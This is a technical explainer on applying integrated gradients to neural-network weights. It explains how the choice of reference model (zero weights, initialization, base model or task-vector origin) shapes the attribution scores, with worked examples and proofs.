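# Choosing the reference point for integrated gradients over model parameters

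## Integrated gradients applied to a model's weights

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that divides a number produced by a neural network among the quantities that went into producing it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) for input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The method needs a second point to compare with the actual input or weights. For an image, this is often an all-black image. For a set of weights, it is another set of weights, which researchers call the baseline and this section calls the reference point, or reference. The choice of reference determines what the attribution scores mean, and weights have no obvious counterpart to the black image.

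### Weights, gradients and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures the network's error on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to move the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point during training.

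Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less compute. It keeps the base weights W₀ fixed and learns an update AB, the product of two thin matrices, so the new weights are W₀ + AB. The fine-tuning difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, entry by entry. Researchers call this difference a task vector when they treat it as a direction that they can scale, add to a model or subtract from it. The task vector's origin is the set of weights from which they measure it, where its coefficient is zero.

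To shrink a model, engineers delete some of its weights (pruning) or store them with fewer bits (quantization), and they score the weights to learn which ones tolerate this. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes scores for quantization, while *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to decide how much capacity each layer's LoRA update should get. Scores are also used to change one thing a model does and leave the rest alone. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the filters, small blocks of weights in an image network, that remove haze or snow from a photograph, in order to adapt those filters to a new task and freeze the others.

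The scores can also help find where a model learned a behaviour. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with its base model and searches for the weight changes that make the fine-tuned model refuse harmful requests. Having both checkpoints allows two direct tests of a chosen set of weights. Restoring resets those weights to their base values in the fine-tuned model, and grafting copies their fine-tuned values into the base model.

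The simplest score would be the size of a weight's change. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rejects this score for networks that repair blurred or noisy pictures. A weight may change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of interest, and a ranking by size is the same whether one is looking for the weights that remove blur or the weights that remove noise. A usable score has to take into account how a weight affects the model's output, which gradients measure.

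### From input features to weights

Let F(x) be a network's score for an input x with features x₁ to xₙ, and let x′ be a baseline input. The 2017 formula gives feature i the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change.

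Averaging matters because the slope at the end of the line can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a score based on the gradient there is also zero, even though the function has risen by 1. The average slope from 0 to 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct increase of 1.

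To score weights, exchange the roles. The input now stays fixed and the weights move:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\theta;\theta') = (\theta_i - \theta'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\theta' + \alpha(\theta - \theta')\big)}{\partial \theta_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here θ is the list of all weights of the target model, the trained model under study, and θᵢ is the i-th weight. The reference θ′ is a second list of weights for the same architecture, so each θᵢ has a corresponding θ′ᵢ. F is now the behaviour score, a single number computed for the model on the fixed inputs. The scores of all weights add up to F(θ) − F(θ′), a property called completeness. A weight with the same value in both lists gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it.

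By convention, α = 0 at the reference and α = 1 at the target, and the change is target minus reference. A positive score means that moving the weight from its reference value to its trained value increased F, on average along the path. If F is a loss, helpful weights get negative scores.

Published formulas are not always consistent about this. Xie and colleagues define their path from the target to the reference, but in the final straight-line version they multiply by target minus reference, which reverses the sign. The derivation by Feng and colleagues contains the same error. It doesn't affect the rankings in either paper, because both take absolute values first, but anyone who wants to know whether a weight helps or hurts has to determine the direction of the path first.

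### The behaviour score

A gradient requires a single number that varies smoothly with the weights, so a behaviour such as "removes blur" or "refuses" must first be expressed as such a number, F. Xie and colleagues use the squared distance between the network's output image and the clean original, so a lower F means better restoration. Hu and colleagues use the language model's ordinary loss on a sample of text. For a choice between two next words, a common F is the logit difference, which is the right word's logit minus the wrong word's. A logit is the raw score the network gives a candidate word before it converts the scores into probabilities, so a larger difference means the model favours the right word more strongly.

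Small changes in F can alter the result substantially. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call F the quantity of interest and show its effect using a picture of a sports car. When F was the score for "sports car", the two most influential hidden units responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When F was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard top. They scored hidden units rather than weights, but the same choice of F arises for weights.

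For open-ended behaviour, a judge's rating of a finished text has no usable gradient with respect to the weights of the model that wrote it, so Arora and colleagues use a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a second model rates every answer. Each rating, minus the group's mean and divided by the group's spread, multiplies the log-probability of that answer, which does have a gradient. The result points towards weights that make highly rated answers more likely. It is a substitute for the gradient of the average rating, and because of the rescaling, scores built on it need not add up to the change in that average.

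The definition of F also includes the fixed inputs. A score from one photograph partly depends on what the photograph shows, so Xie and colleagues average over a whole dataset. For each weight, they also subtract its average absolute score on images with other damage from its average absolute score on blurry images. Weights that matter for every kind of repair therefore rank lower for blur.

### Computing the scores

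Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a sum replaces it.

1. Fix the inputs, the behaviour score F, the target weights θ, the reference θ′ and a number of steps N.
2. For each k from 1 to N, build an intermediate model with the weights θ′ + (k/N)(θ − θ′).
3. Run the inputs through that model, compute F, and compute its gradient with respect to all the weights.
4. Average the N gradients, weight by weight.
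5. Multiply each average by that weight's change, θᵢ − θ′ᵢ.
6. Add up the scores within each filter, row or layer, if the goal is to compare such groups.

As a simple example, suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ and then by w₂, so that F = w₁w₂. Let the reference be (1, 1) and the target (3, 2), so F rises from 1 to 6. The slope with respect to w₁ is w₂, which averages 1.5 along the line. Since w₁ changes by 2, its score is 3. The slope with respect to w₂ is w₁, which averages 2, and w₂ changes by 1, so its score is 2. The two scores add up to 5, the total rise in F. With N = 100, the sum gives 3.01 and 2.01, close to the exact scores. Using gradients only at the target would give 4 and 3, which overshoots the total by 2. If the reference is (0, 0) instead, the exact scores are 3 and 3, even though the trained model and its F are the same.

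Most of the computation is in step 3. One backward pass gives the slopes for all weights at once, so the number of passes depends on the number of steps along the path and the number of input batches, not on the number of weights scored. Changing each weight separately and measuring the effect would take at least one run per weight, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights.

For input features, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in F, and adding steps if they do not. Work on weights has used similar numbers of steps. Xie and colleagues used 100. Feng and colleagues used 50 over eight small batches of images, or 400 gradient passes if every step covers every batch. Hu and colleagues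 settled on 32 intervals, with which they predicted a rise in loss of 0.1026, against a true value of 0.1024. With four intervals, they predicted 0.1042. Their path is short, however, because it runs only from the original weights to their rounded versions. A reference much further from the target probably needs more steps, because F can curve more along a longer path.

Random sampling can reduce the computation. In Expected Gradients, a variant that Arora and colleagues use as a comparison method, each pass evaluates the gradient at one random point on the path, and the average over many passes approaches the same integral. Cui and colleagues use a similar method during fine-tuning. Instead of the N + 1 gradient evaluations that the full sum would need, for each batch they draw one interior point from a path with N = 20 and combine its gradient with those at the two ends. Fine-tuning a model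 with half a billion weights took them 0.87 hours, compared with 0.42 for plain LoRA. However, their formula as printed gives the two ends half of the total weight, while the full sum gives them a twentieth, so it does not faithfully reproduce the integral.

The definition of a group in step 6 varies between papers. Xie and colleagues define a filter as a single K×K block of a convolutional layer. Feng and colleagues add up absolute scores, keep the highest-scoring layers and then pick filters within them. Arora and colleagues score whole rows of weight matrices, and many of these rows correspond to a single neuron. Taking absolute values before adding changes what a group's score means. A filter with two weights that score +3 and −3 has a signed total of 0 and an absolute total of 6. The signed total is the filter's share of the change in F. The absolute total measures the size of the scores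 regardless of sign, and such totals need not add up to the overall change in F.

### Similar methods that follow another path

Several methods use the same integral and also report on the inside of a network, but move something other than the weights. Neuron conductance is the closest relative. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden neuron y as

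$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The path runs from the baseline input to the actual input with all weights fixed at their trained values, so no second model is involved. The formula uses the chain rule to isolate the part of the input attribution that flows through neuron y as the image changes from black to, say, a fireboat.

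The influence-directed explanations of Leino and colleagues average the gradient at a hidden unit over a chosen distribution of inputs. That distribution may be all the images of one class or the points on the line between a baseline image and a real one. The second choice makes the measure close to integrated gradients. This method, too, varies only the inputs. Xie and colleagues conclude that even if one takes gradients with respect to filters along such a path, the change in the output comes from the changing input, so it cannot be attributed directly to a change in the filters.

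"Knowledge neurons" are easier to confuse with weight attribution, partly because of notation. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) wanted to find and edit the places where a language model stores facts such as the capital of Ireland. Their formula scales a quantity w from 0 to its original value in 20 steps. Although w looks like a weight, it is an activation, the value a neuron takes on for one particular prompt. Weights stay the same across prompts. The formula scales one neuron at a time, so its integral is the probability of the correct answer with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron at zero. Dai and colleagues do alter weights afterwards to update or erase a fact, but the scores that guide these edits are for activations.

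Recent papers do not always make clear which path they use. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a "neuron activation analysis" in which a neuron's "parameter vector" goes from zero to its learned value, which mixes the two paths. *Truth Neurons* (2025) is clearer, because it describes activations that change as the input moves from a baseline to a real statement. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) presents a method for editing a model, but the method interpolates between a corrupted image and a cleaned one. A method's purpose therefore does not reliably indicate its path, and one has to check what α multiplies.

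### Four candidates for the reference

Once the target model, the inputs and F are settled, θ′ is the main choice left. With zero weights as the reference, a researcher studies how the behaviour arises as all the weights grow from zero to their trained values. With the random initialization, they study what all of training did to the behaviour, and with the pretrained base model, only what fine-tuning changed. The reference can also be the origin of a task vector, which can be any checkpoint from which someone measured such a vector. The researcher then studies what moving from that checkpoint along that one direction contributes.

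## What completeness divides among the weights

Completeness, the property that the scores of all weights add up to F(θ) − F(θ′), follows from two rules of calculus. Along the straight line between the two models, F depends on a single number, α. Call this function g:

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(\theta' + \alpha(\theta - \theta')\big), \qquad g(0) = F(\theta'), \qquad g(1) = F(\theta).$$

As α grows, every weight moves at once, and weight i moves at the rate θᵢ − θ′ᵢ. The chain rule adds up the effects of all these movements:

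$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(\theta' + \alpha(\theta - \theta')\big)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a slope over an interval equals the rise of the function across it. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 therefore gives

$$F(\theta) - F(\theta') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(\theta;\theta').$$

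Networks with ReLUs have kinks where the slope jumps, so the completeness proof needs a condition on F. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0 instead of 1. Their proof requires a limit on how steep F can be and a gradient at almost every point of the path. Ordinary networks meet the steepness condition on any bounded region of weights, but the gradient condition can fail in special cases. For example, max(x, y) has no gradient where x = y, so if two weights feed a maximum and stay equal along the whole path, their separate scores are undefined.

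The proof also assumes that every point on the path counts equally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness generally fails when a method counts some parts of the path more than others. The formula printed in *IGU-LoRA* does this, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy completeness.

Completeness means that the weights' scores sum to F(θ) − F(θ′). The trained model fixes F(θ), so the choice of reference sets the total before anyone computes a gradient. If the reference model shows the behaviour as strongly as the trained one, the total is zero, and any positive and negative scores cancel.

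A weight that equals its reference value scores zero because its score is multiplied by θᵢ − θ′ᵢ. Likewise, black pixels in an image score zero against a black baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, give the example of a network that has to recognise a blackbird. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) includes a medical example in which a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but gets no score with an all-zero baseline. If the reference is the model before fine-tuning, every weight in a layer that developers freeze scores zero.

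Finally, almost all the gradients come from models that nobody trained, because at most the two ends of the line are trained checkpoints and every point between them is a blend of their weights. For inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a path from a zero baseline begins outside the training data, where nothing has constrained the gradients. Weights aren't drawn from a training set, but a blended model can still perform badly, and its gradients count as much as the trained model's.

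### One trained model, three references

The two-weight network from the previous section shows how much the scores depend on the reference. Its weights are a and b, and F = ab. The trained weights are (3, 2), so F = 6. Along a straight line from the reference to the trained weights, each weight's score is its change multiplied by the average of the other weight's reference and trained values.

| Reference (a, b) | F at the reference | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
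|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights (0, 0) | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 6 |
| Initialization (1, −1) | −1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 7 |
| Base model (2, 2) | 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 2.5 = 0 | 2 |

If the reference is a network with all weights at zero, its output is 0, so the attributions to a and b must add up to the full output of 6. The credit is split equally between them because neither weight has any effect without the other.

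With the initialization as the reference point, the scores divide up the change in F over all of training. F rose from −1 to 6, so the scores add up to 7, which is more than the final output. Most of the credit goes to b, which moved further than a and changed sign. The score of a is low because b is still negative in the blended models along the first third of the path, so raising a lowers F there. This stretch contributes −1/3 to a's score, and the rest of the path contributes 4/3.

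With the base model as the reference point, the attributions divide what fine-tuning added. F rose from 4 to 6 and only a changed, so a receives the whole 2. The weight b receives nothing because fine-tuning did not change it, even though the fine-tuned network would output zero if b were zero.

All three rows are correct, and b's share of the total is 50%, 86% or 0%. A little algebra explains the differences. Write u for the change in a and v for the change in b, and let a′ and b′ be the reference values. Then

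$$F(\theta) - F(\theta') = b'u + a'v + uv.$$

The term b′u is the effect of changing a alone, and a′v is the effect of changing b alone. The product uv is a joint effect that appears only when both weights change. Integrated gradients assigns each weight its own term plus half of the joint effect. If the reference point is zero, the whole total is joint effect. If it is the initialization, a gets −2 + 3 = 1 and b gets 3 + 3 = 6. If it is the base model, v = 0, so there is no joint effect to divide.

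The half comes from a general rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. When F is a product of powers of the changes, each variable's share is proportional to its exponent. If one change has exponent 100 and another has exponent 1, they receive 100/101 and 1/101 of the total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that is also complete, would give them half each, because it averages over every order of switching the variables from reference to target.

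### Choosing the path and the reference

The proof of completeness works for any reference and, with a small change, for any smooth path between the two models. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the same product function, using a path across a square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). One variable's score is the area under the path and the other's is the area above it, so the two scores add up to the area of the square whatever the path's shape.

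In the table's example, if we start from the initialization and change a first, then b, a's score is −2 and b's is 9. If we change b first, a's score is 4 and b's is 3. Both pairs add up to 7, even though the sign of a's score depends on the path. Checking the total can therefore reveal that the integral was computed with too few steps, but not that the reference was a poor choice.

Experiments have not settled which baseline is best for images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested several on 1,000 images by erasing the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measuring how far the model's score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from training images or from uniform noise did well. A blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test erased pixels by blurring them. The article does not name a best baseline. Tests on weights may have the same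 bias, because restoring weights to their base values may favour attribution scores computed from the base model.

Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Besides completeness, they required three properties:

- **Dummy:** a variable that F does not depend on scores zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
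- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

They claimed that only path methods have all four properties, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry here means that two interchangeable variables get equal scores if they have the same baseline value and the same actual value.

Both claims needed correction. The first came from economists' work on sharing costs, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, and Lundstrom and colleagues found that the axioms therefore allow paths that double back. They exclude such paths by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if F never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods are the averages over paths that never reverse direction in any variable. For the second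 claim, about symmetry, Lerma and Lucas built a path that is straight whenever the symmetry axiom applies and curved everywhere else, although they saw no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the scores. They show that, among single paths that never reverse direction, this axiom and symmetry together allow only the straight line. They also prove, without assuming a path, that integrated gradients is the only method for smooth functions that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and a comparison rule. Under this rule, if one function is nowhere steeper in some variable than a second function is in another variable, the first variable's score per unit of change must not be larger than the second's.

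In each of these theorems, the user supplies the reference. The axioms cannot single out zero, because affine scale invariance requires the scores not to change when the units do, and a change of units can include a shift, as it does between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Such a shift can make any reference the zero point. For example, if a researcher records each weight as its difference from the corresponding weight in the base model, the base model is at zero in the new units and all the scores stay the same.

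Implementation invariance also gives a weaker guarantee for weights than for inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted it because training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and they did not want the scores to depend on which weights it reached. Scores for the weights themselves do depend on this. The weights (6, 1) compute the same function as (3, 2), but from the base model (2, 2) they score 6 and −4 instead of 2 and 0. This does not formally break the axiom, since F is now a function of the weights. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already called the axiom pointless when it refers to functions rather than algorithms.

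### An impossibility theorem for inputs, and its reach

Even with the path settled, a complete attribution may answer a different question from the one a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model reacts to small changes in one input feature. The user has two candidate descriptions, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", and must choose between them from the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first description when it is true. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For every method that is complete and linear, and for every decision rule,

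$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axioms. It means that when a function is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable gets the score its own function would get alone.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′). We can keep f the same near x but change it farther away so that f(x′), and therefore the score, takes any value we choose. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features, assuming that the baseline lies outside the interval around x that the user is asking about and that the class of models is rich enough to include these altered functions.

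The failure also occurs outside contrived functions. For random curves of the form axⁿ − x, they prove that under certain baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did better on some of the simpler datasets. Changing the baseline changed the results, but they saw no way to know the right one in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

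The theorem's proof fails for weights because its assumption about rich models does not hold. That assumption requires functions that, near the target value of one weight, depend only on that weight, whatever values the other weights take. Ordinary networks contain no such functions except constant ones. For example, if every weight in the last layer is zero, a weight in an earlier layer cannot affect the output. A version of the theorem for weights would need its own proof.

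The warning behind the theorem does carry over to weights, so nobody should read a weight's score as the effect of a small change to that weight. The trained model is the same in every row of the table, and near (3, 2) a small increase in b raises F at a rate of 3. Yet b scores 3, 6 or 0 depending on the reference, and a suitable reference could give it any other score.

Researchers who want to locate a behaviour usually ask what happens if a weight goes back to its reference value, which is a larger change. The theorem does not cover this question even for inputs, because the baseline then lies inside the interval of interest. Completeness would answer it exactly if only one weight had changed. If two have changed, the score is a compromise between the effect of resetting the weight in the trained model and the effect of copying its trained value into the reference model. With the initialization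 (1, −1) as the reference, returning a to 1 in the trained model lowers F by 4, while copying the trained value of a into the initial model changes F by −2. The score of a is 1, halfway between 4 and −2. With the base model as the reference, both effects and the score are 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly. They estimate that testing whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes about 20,000 model evaluations. Testing billions of individual weights this way is impractical, but restoring or grafting a short list of high-scoring weights needs only a few runs.

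### Three conditions for a reference model

Janzing and colleagues remark that asking how far an input is responsible for an output only makes sense once we specify what the input should have been instead. For images, the usual choice is an uninformative input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", and using that picture as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attribution.

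Xie and colleagues set out what they want from a reference model in place of a black image:

1. It lacks the function of interest, such as removing blur.
2. Its output is still an image with the same content as the input.
3. It lies close to the target model in weight space.

The first condition corresponds to the near-zero score. The second conflicts with the advice for inputs, because the reference model should still do everything except the one function under study, whereas a black image should contain nothing. If the reference produced noise, the total to be divided would include the whole improvement from noise to a recognisable picture, and completeness would assign part of it to weights that merely help to draw a picture. Xie and colleagues meet both conditions by training a network to enlarge clean images and then fine-tuning it to handle blur and noise as well.

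*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) brings the two ideas closer together for medical data. It defines a "perfect counterfactual baseline" as an input that gets a neutral prediction and differs from the real input only in the features that cause the prediction. All other features then score zero, because they equal their baseline values. The counterpart for model parameters would be a reference that differs from the target only in the weights that produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning rarely provides such a reference, since full fine-tuning can change every weight, including many that have little to do with the behaviour.

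Xie and colleagues justify a close reference by saying that it avoids drastic changes and leaves fewer core filters to find, but a shorter list is not more accurate for being short. The two-weight example gives a better reason. The scores from changing a first and from changing b first differ by uv, the joint effect. Halving both changes cuts this difference to a quarter but only halves the effect of each change alone. A closer reference therefore makes the scores depend less on the choice of path.

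The conditions can conflict. In the table, the base model is the closest reference to the target, but its F is already 4. If F measures the behaviour, two thirds of the behaviour was present before fine-tuning, and the scores don't identify which weights produce that part.

The conditions also don't restrict how the reference is produced. An engineer could search for a small change to the trained weights, like the one made to the microscope picture, that disables the removal of blur and leaves everything else intact. This model would satisfy all three conditions, but the scores would describe the engineer's edit, which may involve different weights from those that changed when the model learned to remove blur.

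## Zero weights as the reference

With zero weights as the reference, integrated gradients takes the difference between the trained network's output and its output with every weight set to zero, and divides it among the weights. Each layer of the zero network multiplies its input by zero, so all the logits are zero and every possible answer gets the same probability, whatever the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this is 10% per class. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, on any text. Networks that repair a photograph by adding a correction to it are an exception, because with zero weights the correction is zero and the output is the damaged photograph.

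If F is a logit or a logit difference, the scores add up to F(θ). Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a similar baseline for text inputs, an embedding vector of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). Zero weights meet their recommendation that the baseline score near zero, and do so for every input. But Xie and colleagues wanted a reference that keeps every function except the one under study, and a network with zero weights usually does nothing.

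### One gradient instead of an integral

For one class of networks, the integral has an exact solution. Take a network of L layers with ReLUs between them and no biases (a bias is a number that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights). For positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so scaling one layer's weights by α scales everything after it by α. Scaling all L layers multiplies a logit by α once per layer:

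$$F(\alpha\theta) = \alpha^L F(\theta).$$

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree L. If we differentiate both sides with respect to θᵢ, we find that the slope at the scaled-down model αθ is α^(L−1) times the slope at the trained model. The straight line from zero passes only through such scaled-down models, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\theta;0) = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial F(\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\int_0^1 \alpha^{L-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial F(\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

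The product of a weight and its gradient at the trained model is a common score known as weight times gradient. Here, integrated gradients equals that score divided by L, so both rank the weights in the same order. In the two-weight example with trained weights (3, 2), weight times gradient is 6 for each weight, and integrated gradients from a zero reference is half of that, 3.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proved the general formula for inputs, with any degree k of at least 1 in place of L. Hesse et al. wanted attributions fast enough to compute at every training step, where computing dozens of gradients per example would take too long. A bias-free ReLU network has degree L in its weights but degree 1 in its inputs, so the two scores are equal for inputs.

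The formula is also more accurate than the sum that usually replaces the integral. In a plain 50-layer network, half of each score comes from the last 1.4% of the path, because the slopes before that are much smaller. A sum with 20 equal steps makes every score 2.7 times too large.

### Equal totals for every layer

Scaling a single layer's weights by α multiplies F by α, so F has degree 1 in the weights of each layer. For a function of degree 1, the products of each variable and its slope add up to the function itself, a result known as Euler's theorem. The weight-times-gradient scores in every layer therefore add up to F, and the integrated gradients add up to

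$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{layer } l} \mathrm{IG}_i(\theta;0) = \frac{F(\theta)}{L}.$$

In a ten-layer network with a logit of 20, each layer gets a total score of 2, whatever it does, so ranking the layers by their totals produces a ten-way tie. Averages are misleading too, because they mostly reflect layer size. A layer with a million weights has an average score one thousandth that of a layer with a thousand weights.

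Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, traced a pruning failure they call layer collapse to this effect. An algorithm that deletes the lowest-scoring weights across a whole network takes most of them from the largest layer. At high pruning rates it can empty that layer, which cuts the input off from the output. They also proved that the balance holds at each hidden neuron, where the scores of the incoming weights and bias add up to the same total as those of the outgoing weights.

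Tanaka and colleagues' remedy, SynFlow, deletes weights gradually and recomputes the scores 100 times. As a large layer shrinks, its remaining weights score higher relative to those in other layers, which protects it. SynFlow uses no data. Its F multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. In a plain network this F is homogeneous of degree L, so SynFlow's scores are exactly L times the integrated gradients from zero. When networks were pruned before training, in 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, SynFlow consistently gave the best accuracy when fewer than about one weight in 30 remained.

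### Biases, skip connections and losses

The formula fails when the network has biases, because they pass through fewer layers than most weights do. Suppose F = vw + b, where v and w are weights in two successive layers and b is a bias in the second. With v = w = 2 and b = 3, F is 7. Weight times gradient gives v, w and b scores of 4, 4 and 3. Integrated gradients from zero halves the weights' scores but not the bias's, giving 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. The integral therefore changes the ranking here, moving the bias from last place to first.

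Biases also make the layer totals unequal. Tanaka and colleagues give a corrected law, in which the scores of a layer's weights plus the scores of all biases in that layer and later ones add up to the same total for every layer. Their law holds at each point of the path from zero, so it carries over to integrated gradients. Another option is to build the network without biases. Hesse and colleagues did this and lost surprisingly little accuracy in two kinds of task.

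A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's weights. This affects the result of Hesse and colleagues for weights, though not for inputs, because the bypass has no weight that shrinks along the path. The logit becomes a sum of products that contain different numbers of weights. As long as no ReLU switches on or off along the path, integrated gradients splits a product of k weights into k equal shares, while weight times gradient gives every weight the full product. For example, if F = u(1 + w) and both weights are 1, the integrated gradients are 1.5 for u and 0.5 for w, whereas weight times gradient gives 2 and 1. Language models depart further from the formula, because the softmax in their attention layers and many of their activation functions aren't homogeneous either.

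The formula also fails when F is a loss, but the layers still have equal attribution totals. The loss depends on the weights only through the logits, and scaling one layer changes the logits in the same way as scaling any other. Each of the L layers therefore has a total of (F(θ) − F(0))/L.

Integrated gradients changes how much each example counts compared with weight-times-gradient scores, which use the gradient at only one point. Take a yes-or-no classifier that answers two questions correctly, one with a logit of 10 and the other with a logit of 1. The logistic loss is almost flat at 10, so in an average of weight-times-gradient scores, the logit's gradient on the less confident example counts about 5,900 times as much as on the more confident one. With integrated gradients, it counts about 5.5 times as much. One-point scores based on a loss thus mostly reflect the examples on which the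 model is wrong or uncertain.

### Weights that feed a normalization layer

A normalization layer rescales its input signals to a standard spread. Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, uses each neuron's mean and spread over a batch of examples. Doubling all the weights that feed such a neuron also doubles the spread, so the normalized signal stays the same. Scaling these weights together therefore doesn't change F, and their weight-times-gradient scores sum to zero, as Tanaka and colleagues point out. These scores also sum to zero in every scaled-down copy of the network, so the weights' integrated gradients do too.

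A signed total of zero for a filter or layer in front of a normalization layer is not evidence that it is unimportant, because its individual weights can still have large scores that cancel. Completeness still holds, so the credit goes to other parameters, such as the normalization layer's scale and shift and the weights of the final layer.

The argument fails very close to zero. A normalization layer adds a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the signal has a spread of 1 at the trained weights, its normalized version already reaches 95% of full strength when the weights are at 1% of their trained values. If only these weights grow from zero while the rest of the network keeps its trained values, nearly all of their effect falls within the first 1% of the path, and a sum with 50 equal steps captures only about 3% of that effect. If the whole network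 grows from zero, the later layers are still tiny in this part of the path, so it adds little to the scores.

Batch normalization also behaves differently after training, when it normally applies a fixed scale and shift based on a stored mean and variance. Scaling the weights in front of it then does change the output, so anyone who publishes such scores should state which mode they used.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually recompute the normalization for each input, so this second exception does not arise. Many of them keep a running sum of their layers' outputs and normalize it before passing it to each layer. If such a model has no biases and its embedding matrix doesn't also produce the logits, the scale-invariant group consists of the embedding matrix and all the matrices whose outputs are added to the sum. Apart from the stretch of the path near the start,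 the attributions of these matrices sum to zero, even though the model could not work without them.

### Pruning one neuron at a time

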